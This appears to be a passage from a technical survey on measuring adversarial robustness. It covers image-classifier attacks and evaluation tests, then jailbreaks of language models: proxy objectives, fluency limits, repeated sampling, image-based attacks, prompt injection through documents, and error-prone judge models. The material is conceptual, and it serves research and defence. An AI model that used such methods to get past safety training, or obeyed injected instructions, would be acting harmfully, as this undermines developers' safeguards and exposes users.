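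On 49 models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. The accuracy was more than ten points lower in 13 cases and more than thirty points lower in eight. Many of these papers had tried to follow published advice on evaluation. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. For random defences, the gradient attacks average 20 gradients at each step, and FAB is left out because it stops so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change reverses the misclassification.

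### Attacks designed for the defence

Developers tune a standard attack against the defences that exist at the time, so a new defence may block it by accident. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works and within the limits of the threat model. Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation without an adaptive attack "fundamentally flawed". They cite the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the adversary knows everything about it except a secret key.

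Uesato and colleagues tested a proposed detector that uses a generative model to estimate how natural an image looks and flags images that score too low. It caught 99.7% of ordinary PGD perturbations while wrongly flagging 1% of natural images. They then added the naturalness score to the attack's objective, so that PGD searched for images that were both misclassified and natural. The detector caught none of these, and the attack could produce images that scored as more natural than the originals.

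Results like these changed how researchers evaluate defences. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Even so, using existing techniques, they reduced the accuracy of thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, almost all tested this way, substantially below the published figures. The developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Several had also chosen an objective under which a higher loss did not mean a better attack, so even a perfect search could have missed a successful attack.

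Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, which seems compatible with using AutoAttack as a minimum test. An automatic attack that succeeds refutes a claim of robustness with little effort, but a person still has to ask why when one fails. Athalye and colleagues add that artificially limiting the attacker's computing time does not make a defence robust. A defence is no more robust if it makes each perturbation take ten seconds to find instead of one.

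Researchers still propose defences that later attacks break. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still effective in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and protects only against the kind of perturbation used in training.

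## Measuring how far an attack falls short of the worst case

A failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the attack is weak, and verifiers can determine which only for small networks.

For larger networks, researchers can run the attack on a problem they know has a solution, or compare its results with the best results from many other attacks.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compare the evaluation of a defence to a mathematical proof. Critics usually refute a claim of robustness by producing adversarial examples. This is like refuting a supposed proof that P ≠ NP by finding a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, when it would be much easier to point to a mistake on line 9. They therefore propose a test of the evaluation itself. The tester builds a near-copy of the defended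 model that certainly has an adversarial example for each image, and reruns the original attack on it. For one image $x$, the steps are:

1. Draw random points well inside the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around $x$, and at least one point on its boundary.
2. Run $x$ and all these points through every layer of the network except the last, and record the outputs.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the two groups, with $x$ and the inner points in class 0 and the boundary points in class 1. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
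4. Attach the new layer to the rest of the network, which stays unchanged, and scale its weights so that the logits have their usual range.
5. Run the original attack from $x$ and record whether it finds an admissible point in class 1.

Every boundary point from step 1 is an adversarial example for the new classifier, so a strong enough attack should always succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the tested attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require a score of at least 0.95.

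FGSM fails the test on the four-pixel classifier that first rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1, with a budget of 0.06. All points within 0.03 of the original image round back to it. Darkening the left column and brightening the right one by 0.06 gives a boundary point that rounds to a different image, so a new last layer can separate this point from the inner ones. FGSM still returns the original image. If the new layer gives all four pixels equal weight, an attack that ignores the rounding when computing the gradient reaches the boundary point in one step.

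The tester can make the test harder by adding inner points or by placing the border between the classes closer to the planted points. Because the test can be too easy or too hard, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then tries about one random point for each query the attack made. If random sampling succeeds nearly as often as the attack, a high score means little.

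### How published evaluations did

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, and eleven of the evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, but no one was known to have broken the other two.

In one of these, by Sarkar and co-authors, the original attack scored 0.04, so it missed the planted example on 96% of images. The code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack, which altered the model's behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0 and reduced the defence's accuracy from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

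The other defence, by Yang and co-authors, uses a detector to reject manipulated images. Detectors need two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example, and in the inverted version, the attack has to find one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one version but should not pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

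Passing the test does not prove that an evaluation is sound, since two faulty evaluations passed it. In one, the attack worked properly, but the evaluators had given it the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the mistake on images that the model already misclassified. The test cannot reveal this error, because the modified classifier always labels the original image correctly. In the other, random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy.

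Four of the later attacks that had broken these defences also scored below 0.95, so even stronger attacks on those defences may exist.

### Finding solutions by brute force

Testers can leave the model unchanged if they can find a solution by brute force. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). GPT-2 is an early language model that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacker tries to make it continue a fixed passage with a particular token by placing a few chosen tokens before the passage.

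To build the test cases, they took passages from Wikipedia and tried up to a million token sequences in front of each. Some passages almost always led to the same continuation. After "Barack", for example, the model nearly always writes "Obama", but if an opening bracket comes just before the name, it may write a closing bracket instead. They kept these passages and set as the goal a rare continuation that appeared for about one in a million sequences. The attack passes if it finds any sequence that produces this continuation.

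They tested ARCA and GBDA, two of the leading text attacks at the time, first with the number of tokens for which brute force had found a solution and then with more:

| Tokens allowed | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| same number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

A perfect attack would score 100% in every row. The same paper also tested both attacks on Vicuna, a chatbot whose training was meant to prevent toxic replies. With 30 tokens, neither attack made it produce toxic text in more than 8% of cases. This low rate could reflect weak attacks rather than robust training, because both attacks missed most of the solutions known to exist on GPT-2, which is easier to attack. Carlini and colleagues therefore treat Vicuna's robustness as an open question.

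Brute force can supply only solutions common enough for it to find, so an attack that passed every case might still miss one that occurs once in a trillion sequences.

### Curves and the best of several attacks

These tests show whether an attack can find a known solution, but not how much better another attack would do on the real model. For that, researchers compare attacks over a range of budgets. Let $d_a(x)$ be the size of the smallest successful perturbation that attack $a$ finds for input $x$, or zero if the model already misclassifies $x$. The robustness–perturbation curve is the share of the $n$ test inputs that withstand the attack at each budget:

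$$\rho_a(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \mathbb{I}\left[d_a(x) > \varepsilon\right]$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy and falls as the budget grows. The ideal curve uses the true smallest perturbation for each input, so a measured curve never lies below it.

Suppose a model classifies three inputs correctly, and two attacks find successful perturbations of these sizes:

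| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

At a budget of 0.35, each attack alone fools the model on one input, leaving an accuracy of 67%, but together they fool it on two, leaving 33%.

Sheatsley and colleagues built a pool of 576 attacks, 568 of them new, by recombining the parts of eight known attacks. They combined four loss functions, three rules for weighting the pixels, three norms and four optimisers. A random starting point was optional, as was a change of variables that keeps pixels within the brightness range. Their theoretical Pareto Ensemble Attack uses, at each budget, whichever attack in the pool leaves the lowest accuracy. They rank real attacks by the area between each attack's curve and the ensemble's.

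The Pareto Ensemble Attack chooses one attack for all inputs at a given budget. In the example, it would leave 67% at a budget of 0.35, while choosing separately for each input leaves 33%. It is therefore a weaker standard than the best result for each input.

None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget. Comparing attacks at a single point can also be misleading. On MNIST, Sheatsley and colleagues first ranked attacks by the budget needed to push accuracy below 1%. Two $\ell_2$ attacks, DeepFool and FAB, reduced accuracy sharply at very small budgets but never quite brought it down to 1%, so they ranked 136th and 137th out of 192.

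### A score for each attack

AttackBench, the comparison by Cinà and colleagues, takes the smallest perturbation that any attack in its pool found for each input, and measures how close each attack comes to this combined result. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, and let $U_a$ and $U_{\text{best}}$ be the areas under the attack's curve and the combined curve up to $\varepsilon_0$. The optimality index is

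$$\text{Optimality}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - U_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - U_{\text{best}}}$$

where $\rho(0)$ is ordinary accuracy. An attack that matches the best result on every input scores 1, and one that never succeeds within $\varepsilon_0$ scores 0.

In the example, $\rho(0) = 1$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.5$. The area under a curve is the average perturbation size, with anything above 0.5 counted as 0.5:

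$$U_A = \frac{0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5}{3} \approx 0.367, \qquad U_B = \frac{0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5}{3} = 0.4, \qquad U_{\text{best}} = \frac{0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5}{3} = 0.3$$

Attack A therefore scores $(0.5 - 0.367)/(0.5 - 0.3) \approx 67\%$, and attack B scores $(0.5 - 0.4)/(0.5 - 0.3) = 50\%$.

Each attack's score depends on the other attacks in the pool. If a third attack fooled the model on input 2 with a perturbation of size 0.1, the combined area would fall to 0.233, and the scores of A and B would drop to 50% and 38%.

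Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and allowed each at most 2,000 queries per image, counting forward and backward passes through the model. The two highest average scores on five CIFAR-10 models were:

| Ball | Highest | Second |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% |
| $\ell_1$ | PDPGD, 93.2% | Auto-PGD, 90.9% |
| $\ell_2$ | DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.9% each | |
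| $\ell_\infty$ | targeted Auto-PGD, 97.6% | Auto-PGD, 97.5% |

No attack reached 100%, so even the leading attacks missed smaller perturbations that others found.

The software affected scores as much as the choice of attack did. Auto-PGD for $\ell_1$ scored 90.9% with its developers' code and about 26% with the version in ART, a widely used library. By default, ART restarted the attack from five random points instead of one, which used up the queries before the attack could try smaller budgets. For $\ell_2$ on ImageNet, the developers' version of Auto-PGD scored 36.2% with cross-entropy loss, and another library's version scored 95.9% with the DLR loss.

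### Attack frontiers

Scionis and colleagues build on this index and call the combined curve of a pool its attack frontier. Their pool contains seven attack algorithms for four norms, with random restarts and versions aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. Running all of these on every model takes a lot of computation, so they look for a combination that takes less and comes close to the frontier.

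A greedy procedure chooses the combination. At each step, it gives more queries to whichever attack raises the average optimality index most per extra query, and it stops when the total reaches the limit. The combinations were chosen using 17 defended models and tested on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image.

For $\ell_2$, the combination with 4,000 queries matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality index on 12 of the 13 test models. With 12,000 queries, the combinations matched or exceeded it on all 13 models for $\ell_1$, 12 for $\ell_2$ and 10 for $\ell_\infty$. This comparison may favour the new combinations, because they come from the same pool as the frontier and AutoAttack does not. AutoAttack also tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per model and interpolated between the results.

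Robust accuracy at the usual single budget for each norm gives a comparison that does not depend on the frontier. With 12,000 queries, the new combinations were at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 models for $\ell_2$ and on 10 for $\ell_1$, but on only 5 for $\ell_\infty$. Average robust accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower under the new combinations than under AutoAttack for $\ell_2$, and 0.2 points higher for $\ell_\infty$. AutoAttack therefore still has a slight advantage for $\ell_\infty$, the most common setting, but it had clearly overestimated robustness to $\ell_2$ perturbations.

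### Current standings of defences

When Scionis and colleagues changed the $\ell_2$ budget, most of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences they tested changed rank. For $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved by at least two places.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, they divide the area under each defence's curve by the area under a "defence frontier", the curve obtained by using the most robust model for each input. The table shows the top-ranked defence for each norm on CIFAR-10 and its rank for the other norms.

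| Defence | $\ell_0$ | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and co-authors, trained for $\ell_0$ | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Jiang and co-authors, trained for $\ell_1$ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, trained for $\ell_2$ | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Gowal and co-authors, trained for $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |

Each leader was trained for the norm in which it leads, and the $\ell_\infty$ leader ranks in the lower half for every other norm. At the standard budget of $8/255$, two other models score higher than the $\ell_\infty$ leader, with 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with its 66.5%. The test used 1,000 images, so each of these figures has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the order of close competitors is uncertain. On ImageNet, models by Singh and co-authors lead for all four norms.

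### The best of a pool is still only a bound

The frontier of any pool lies on or above the ideal curve, but how far above is unknown. If every attack in the pool has the same weakness, adding more attacks with that weakness will not reveal it. Ordinary gradient attacks on the rounded four-pixel classifier, for example, would all fail, so their results would all match the frontier they form. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it may misjudge defences that hide their gradients.

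The same uncertainty affects comparisons between defences. Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries can only lower the new curve. This is a sensible way to save computation, and it shows which defence would look better after 12,000 queries, but it doesn't prove which is more robust, because the established defence's true curve may be much lower than the measured one.

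### Audits of the weakest inputs

Robust accuracy is an average over test images, so it does not show how easily the weakest ones fail. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) creates weak cases on purpose. It borrows the idea from privacy audits, in which researchers insert marked examples, called canaries, into the training data.

To choose the canaries, they train a reference model and look for images that it should be easy to push across a decision boundary. They treat the margin $m(x)$ between the true class and its strongest rival as linear and estimate its lowest value in the $\ell_\infty$ ball as

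$$m(x) - \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x m(x)\|_1$$

which is the dual-norm formula for linear models. They take the training images with the lowest values, replace each label with that of the rival class, and train the defence on the altered data. For every canary whose false label the new model has learned, they run a targeted attack to make the model predict the true label again.

A model adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images given false labels as canaries, learned 67.40% of those labels. Within a budget of $8/255$, the attack restored the true label for 91.10% of these canaries, and two thirds of those recoveries needed no more than $4/255$. An ordinary attack on correctly classified test images succeeded only 36.82% of the time. Two other training methods, MART and TRADES, had similar robust accuracy, but their recovery rates were 88.59% and 64.29%, a difference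 that could not be seen from robust accuracy alone.

Jung and Szyller also audited two certified defences. With randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, the average certified $\ell_2$ radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. No attack succeeded within a certified radius.

A canary is an unusual input because its label contradicts what the model learns from similar images. Unsurprisingly, a small change restores the correct answer, and the recovery rate does not estimate how often real images fail. Jung and Szyller say that the audit shows nothing about an average sample. The audit also requires retraining, so it tests a training method rather than one finished model.

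### Searching every scene a program can draw

*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (Nugent and Deng, 2026) looks for the single worst input a model could receive. To make this search possible, it uses programs that draw a scene from 13 to 69 numbers, which control properties such as lighting, layout and pose. The programs also compute the correct answer for each scene, so an attacker can search all possible settings for the one with the largest error.

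Nugent and Deng attack each model with six search methods that need only its outputs. Each method gets a million queries per model, for a total of 150 million queries per task across 25 models. They also test each model on the worst scenes found for the others. In theory, some of these methods would eventually come arbitrarily close to the true worst case, but nobody knows how long that would take or can tell when a search has got that close. Nugent and Deng therefore report an "evaluation worst case", the worst error their procedure found, and limit their claims to it.

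On a task that involves locating a person's joints, this figure was 742 millimetres for ordinary training on random scenes and 389 for their adversarial training method. They also compared the training methods under attacks of different strengths, measuring an attack's strength by the error it causes in a model trained the ordinary way. Testing with one weak attack would have missed two results. On three of the four tasks, the methods performed almost equally under weak attacks, and the advantage of adversarial training appeared only as the attacks became stronger. On the fourth, the advantage was clear even under weak attacks, but the adversarially trained model's error rose suddenly under the strongest ones.

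### What a report of an attack should contain

In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues start from the principle that a claim of robustness must be open to refutation. Their advice and the later experiments suggest that a sound report should include the following:

- **The threat model.** The report should state the attacker's goal and knowledge and the exact admissible set. If a defence claims robustness to $\ell_2$ perturbations of size 1.5, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size 0.1 refutes the claim only if its $\ell_2$ size is also within 1.5.
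- **The attack as it actually ran.** Readers need the software version, loss, step size, number of steps, restarts and total queries. A default setting accounted for most of the difference between 90.9% and 26% in AttackBench.
- **The attempts to defeat this particular defence.** The report should explain why the defence might block existing attacks and how the evaluators changed them in response.
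- **A test with a known solution.** The attack's score should appear beside that of random sampling with a similar number of queries.
- **Results at several budgets.** The curve should combine all attacks input by input, and should extend to a budget so large that every attack ought to succeed.
- **A claim no stronger than the evidence.** "67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack" is a measurement, while "67.8% robust accuracy" is a claim about every admissible perturbation. If a certified lower bound exists, the report should give both figures.

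## Admissible inputs and attack objectives for language models

Someone who attacks a language model usually wants a reply that the developer trained the model not to give, such as instructions for a crime. An input that gets such a reply is a jailbreak. The attack is still a search through allowed inputs, but it is less obvious which inputs to allow and how to score the reply.

### Prompts have no natural limit

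An attacker chooses a prompt $q$ from a set $Q$ of admissible prompts, because tokens are discrete and adding a small $\delta$ to a prompt has no meaning.

With images, the goal of the attack suggests a limit on how much the attacker may change the input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers required the new image to stay close to the old one. With language models, the attacker wants a forbidden reply, which is forbidden whatever the prompt. The prompt therefore need not resemble the original request, and the attacker loses nothing by changing it completely, much like the spammer in the taxonomy of Gilmer and colleagues.

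Allowing every prompt would be too permissive, because an attacker could then ask the model to repeat a harmful passage included in the prompt. Rando and colleagues call such attacks trivial but find no agreed rule for excluding them. Some threat models also let the attacker retrain the model. This would be pointless for an image classifier, since anyone can train one to be inaccurate.

Researchers therefore set limits of other kinds. The simplest is a number of tokens. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, give typical vocabulary sizes of about 30,000 to 150,000 tokens. With 100,000 tokens, the number of strings of length 20 is

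$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}$$

The smallest of these vocabularies gives about $3.5 \times 10^{89}$ strings and the largest about $3.3 \times 10^{103}$, too many to try them all. But the usual $\ell_\infty$ set for a CIFAR-10 image is far larger, with up to $10^{3780}$ images, and gradient attacks search it well. The size of the set is therefore not the main reason text is hard to search.

A second limit is which part of the input the attacker can change. A chatbot places the user's message between fixed markers and adds another marker before the reply. Carlini and colleagues let the attacker change only the user's message, not the markers or the earlier conversation. This makes the attack harder because the attacker does not control the text immediately before the reply. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in a document or email that the model will read, and so controls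 even less of the input.

### Fluency and cost

Some attacks produce strings of gibberish that a filter could easily reject. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, turn this observation into an admissible set. They counted how often each token follows each other token in a collection of a trillion tokens, which includes web pages, books and code. For eight consecutive tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$, the perplexity is

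$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

where $P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})$ is the estimated probability that $w_n$ follows $w_{n-1}$. Rare pairs raise the perplexity. A prompt is admissible if the perplexity of every run of eight tokens is below 38,276, a threshold chosen to admit 99.9% of ordinary text.

The perplexity limit allows an occasional odd word but not a long stretch of gibberish. If six of the seven pairs each have a probability of 1 in 100 and the other has a probability of 1 in a billion, the perplexity is $(10^{12} \cdot 10^{9})^{1/7} = 1{,}000$, which is allowed. If three pairs each have a probability of 1 in a billion and the other four 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100,000, which is over the limit.

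Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to this limit and tested them on ten models. The strongest attack's average success rate fell only from 89% to 82%, so most of the vulnerability remains even when attacks must use fairly ordinary text. They did not use the target model to measure fluency because they feared that attacks would need much more computation without the model becoming more robust.

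Ehghaghi and colleagues treat the attacker's computation as part of the threat model. If one model complies with a harmful request immediately and another complies on the tenth attempt, an evaluation that allows ten attempts counts both as broken. The researchers instead plot the share of successful attacks against the computation used. For one gradient-based attack, reaching a 50% success rate took an average of 20 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and 400 trillion on a model from the same family with 7 billion. An attack that inserts the request into ready-made templates reached the same rate with 8 trillion operations on the smaller model and 23 trillion on the larger. Each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation, which explains much of the twentyfold increase for the gradient-based attack without any greater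 resistance to it.

A token count or a fluency threshold limits the set of admissible prompts. A budget for queries or computation limits only the search of that set, so an attack may exhaust its budget before it finds a successful prompt that the set contains. Ehghaghi and colleagues accept this because they think a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead give the attacker ample computation, and argue that a defence is not secure in the cryptographic sense if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. The choice depends on the purpose, since the cost of an attack matters to a company that faces ordinary criminals but can fall quickly when someone finds a better algorithm.

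### The worst attack in a family

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, includes both kinds of limit in one definition. An attack is a function $a$ that turns an ordinary input into a potentially malicious one, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the family of admissible attacks. Limits on the attacker's knowledge, queries, computation and time determine which attacks belong to the family. The robustness of a model $f$ is

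$$\text{AdvRobustness}(f) = 1 - \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \text{Risk}(a, f)$$

where the risk is the probability that the attack produces an undesirable output, multiplied by the severity of the consequences on a scale from 0 to 1.

Here the adversary must use one attack for all inputs, whereas in the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues it chooses separately for each input. Suppose the family contains two attacks, each of which succeeds on 60 of 100 requests, and together they cover 90. If every success has severity 1, the worst risk in the family is 0.6 and the robustness is 0.4. An adversary who could choose the better attack for each request would reduce the robustness to 0.1. The two definitions agree only if the family also contains a combined attack that makes this choice for each request, so the result depends on which attacks the evaluator includes in the family.

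Maloyan also proves a guarantee for attacks that stay within a fixed distance of the original input. If the model gives no undesirable outputs on unmodified inputs, the probability that such an attack causes one is at most the share of inputs for which some nearby input changes the model's decision. The guarantee does not cover jailbreaks, which can be any distance from the original input, and for which Maloyan offers only a curve fitted to data.

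### Making a chosen opening likely

An exact objective would score a reply 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not. Boreiko and colleagues observe that having such a perfect judge would be equivalent to solving the jailbreak problem, presumably because a provider could use it to block every harmful reply.

A simpler test is to look for forbidden words, as Carlini and colleagues did. But this test has no useful gradient, and the attacker cannot apply it until the model has written its reply. Many attacks therefore use a proxy. The attacker chooses an opening $t$ for the reply, such as a phrase of agreement, and looks for a prompt that makes it likely:

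$$\min_{q \in Q}\; -\ln p(t \mid q)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss of a targeted attack, with the opening in place of the target class. It often works because, as Carlini and colleagues found, a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it.

The proxy can still rank prompts wrongly, as in this invented example:

| Prompt | Probability of the opening | Proxy loss | Probability of a harmful reply |
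|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.51 | 5% |
| B | 10% | 2.30 | 20% |

The attacker prefers A, although B produces harmful replies four times as often. Most replies that open agreeably under A are harmless, and at least half of the harmful replies under B don't open agreeably.

Both problems occur in practice. Carlini and colleagues found a few cases in which the chatbot Vicuna produced the forbidden phrase and then took it back, once by saying it was joking. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025), a benchmark for methods that score harmfulness, includes "useless affirmations", which are replies that start by agreeing but offer nothing harmful.

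A model can also be unlikely to begin with the chosen opening without being any safer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) compares the losses of several models on a stock phrase of agreement after a harmless request for a blog post about software. The losses differ widely, so the proxy does not treat models equally. Several versions trained for safety have extremely high losses, probably because their training data included similar phrases. An attack that aims for this phrase may therefore fail on such a model even if the model would give a harmful reply that starts differently.

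### Judges that make mistakes

Researchers now usually ask another language model to judge from the reply whether an attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with 6,642 human labels. The replies came from four models under five kinds of attack. People rated each reply for compliance, from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. They did not rate whether the instructions in the reply would work.

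Many judges did little better than chance (50%) on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. One widely used judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. For another judge, the probability of scoring a harmful reply above a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

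These figures overstate the problem for replies in general, because the people labelled only replies that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals. But flagged replies are the ones that count as successes, and many of them were harmless.

An attack on an image classifier can only overstate robustness, but a judge that flags harmless replies can make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose a model never gives a harmful reply to some request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its replies. If the attacker collects 100 independent replies, the probability of at least one false success is

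$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A longer search then makes the measurement worse. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that collects replies to many slightly altered prompts had the highest success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after correction for the share of flagged replies that were really harmful.

On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong, so using several judges does not solve the problem. Collecting several flagged replies for each request, or using requests that are easier to judge, helps more. Average accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 easiest of the 100 requests.

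Judges can also be attacked. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) finds that carefully chosen text can inflate the scores they give, and that their resistance depends heavily on the model and the wording of its instructions. Rando and colleagues add that a defence can seem nearly perfect because its filter resembles the judge, even if both miss the same harmful replies.

### Success as a probability

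A language model usually picks each token at random from its predicted distribution, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a harmful reply the next. Carlini and colleagues suggest counting an attack as successful if the probability of a harmful reply exceeds some threshold, although they removed the randomness in their own experiments.

The threshold matters because a model that samples from its full distribution gives every possible text a nonzero probability. With unlimited attempts, every such model would eventually write something harmful. A useful claim must therefore specify either a probability or a number of attempts. If no admissible prompt has more than a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is at most 0.1%.

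Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, study how success grows with the number of attempts. Let $\theta_i$ be the probability that one attempt succeeds on request $i$. If the attempts are independent, the expected success rate after $N$ attempts on each of $K$ requests is

$$\text{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[1 - (1-\theta_i)^N\right]$$

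An attack that always works on 30% of requests and never on the others has a success rate of 30% for any number of attempts $N$. An attack that works 5% of the time on every request starts much lower but reaches 54% after 15 attempts. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was weaker than another with one attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on single attempts can therefore be wrong for an attacker who can automate thousands of attempts.

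One method forecasts an attack's success rate over many attempts from a smaller number by assuming that the per-attempt success probabilities $\theta_i$ of the requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests on which the attack has still failed after $N$ attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to $N^{-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is small if many requests have a success probability close to zero. If the attack has failed on 40% of requests after 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.4, it should still have failed on about $40\% \times 10^{-0.4} \approx 16\%$ after 1,000. From 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. The forecast applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and a different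 attack may do better.

An attacker with a fixed budget has to divide it between improving the prompt and collecting more replies. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found that existing attacks spent almost everything on the prompt. Collecting more replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, and many common ways of improving the prompt had little effect on how harmful the replies were. Part of this gain may be false, because the judge they used to score replies has flagged many that people later rated harmless. However, the human ratings in *A Coin Flip for Safety* also show no consistent rise in harmfulness as attacks improve their prompts, which suggests that the proxy objective is a poor guide to harmfulness.

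### Searching text and searching images

Each token enters the network as a list of numbers, fixed for that token. A gradient can show how to change these numbers to reduce the loss, but the result usually does not correspond to any token, and the nearest token may have a quite different effect. This problem hardly arises with images, because pixels can change in very small steps.

Carlini and colleagues compared text and image attacks using multimodal models, which accept both. They used PGD to change the image, with no effective limit on the size of the change, and made all four models they tested produce the chosen toxic text every time. Two of these models were built on Vicuna, against which text attacks had rarely succeeded, so training had not removed Vicuna's ability to produce such text. But an image can give the language model input vectors that no sequence of tokens would produce,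 so success with images does not prove that a successful text prompt exists. Carlini and colleagues only conjectured that one does, and predicted that better text attacks would also succeed.

Later results fit the prediction. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported that adaptive attacks had defeated 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% against most of them. *Claudini* (March 2026) reports that AI agents now devise attack algorithms stronger than earlier automated ones.

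Rando and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both write, however, that expert humans find jailbreaks that automated methods miss, whereas simple programs had long outperformed people at attacking image classifiers. *Claudini* compares its algorithms only with other automated ones, so it does not settle whether humans keep this advantage. As long as they do, a person with a new attack may still jailbreak a model that withstands every available program.

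### Does the formal model still apply?

Rando and colleagues conclude that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate, and that another decade of work may bring no meaningful progress. The problems are harder to define because "harmful" has no formal meaning and there is no natural limit on the inputs an attacker may use. Without a precise objective or input set, attacks are hard to optimise and defenders have no exact property to prove. Evaluation depends on fallible judges, and often on commercial systems that change without notice, so other researchers cannot repeat the tests. Even robustness in norm balls, which has none of these difficulties, remains largely unsolved.

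Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a classifier must answer "cat" for cats and only for cats, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own. Another objection they discuss is that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. This seems partly right, since Gilmer and colleagues had already complained that norm balls described no real attacker, but making a problem more realistic does not make its results easier to measure.

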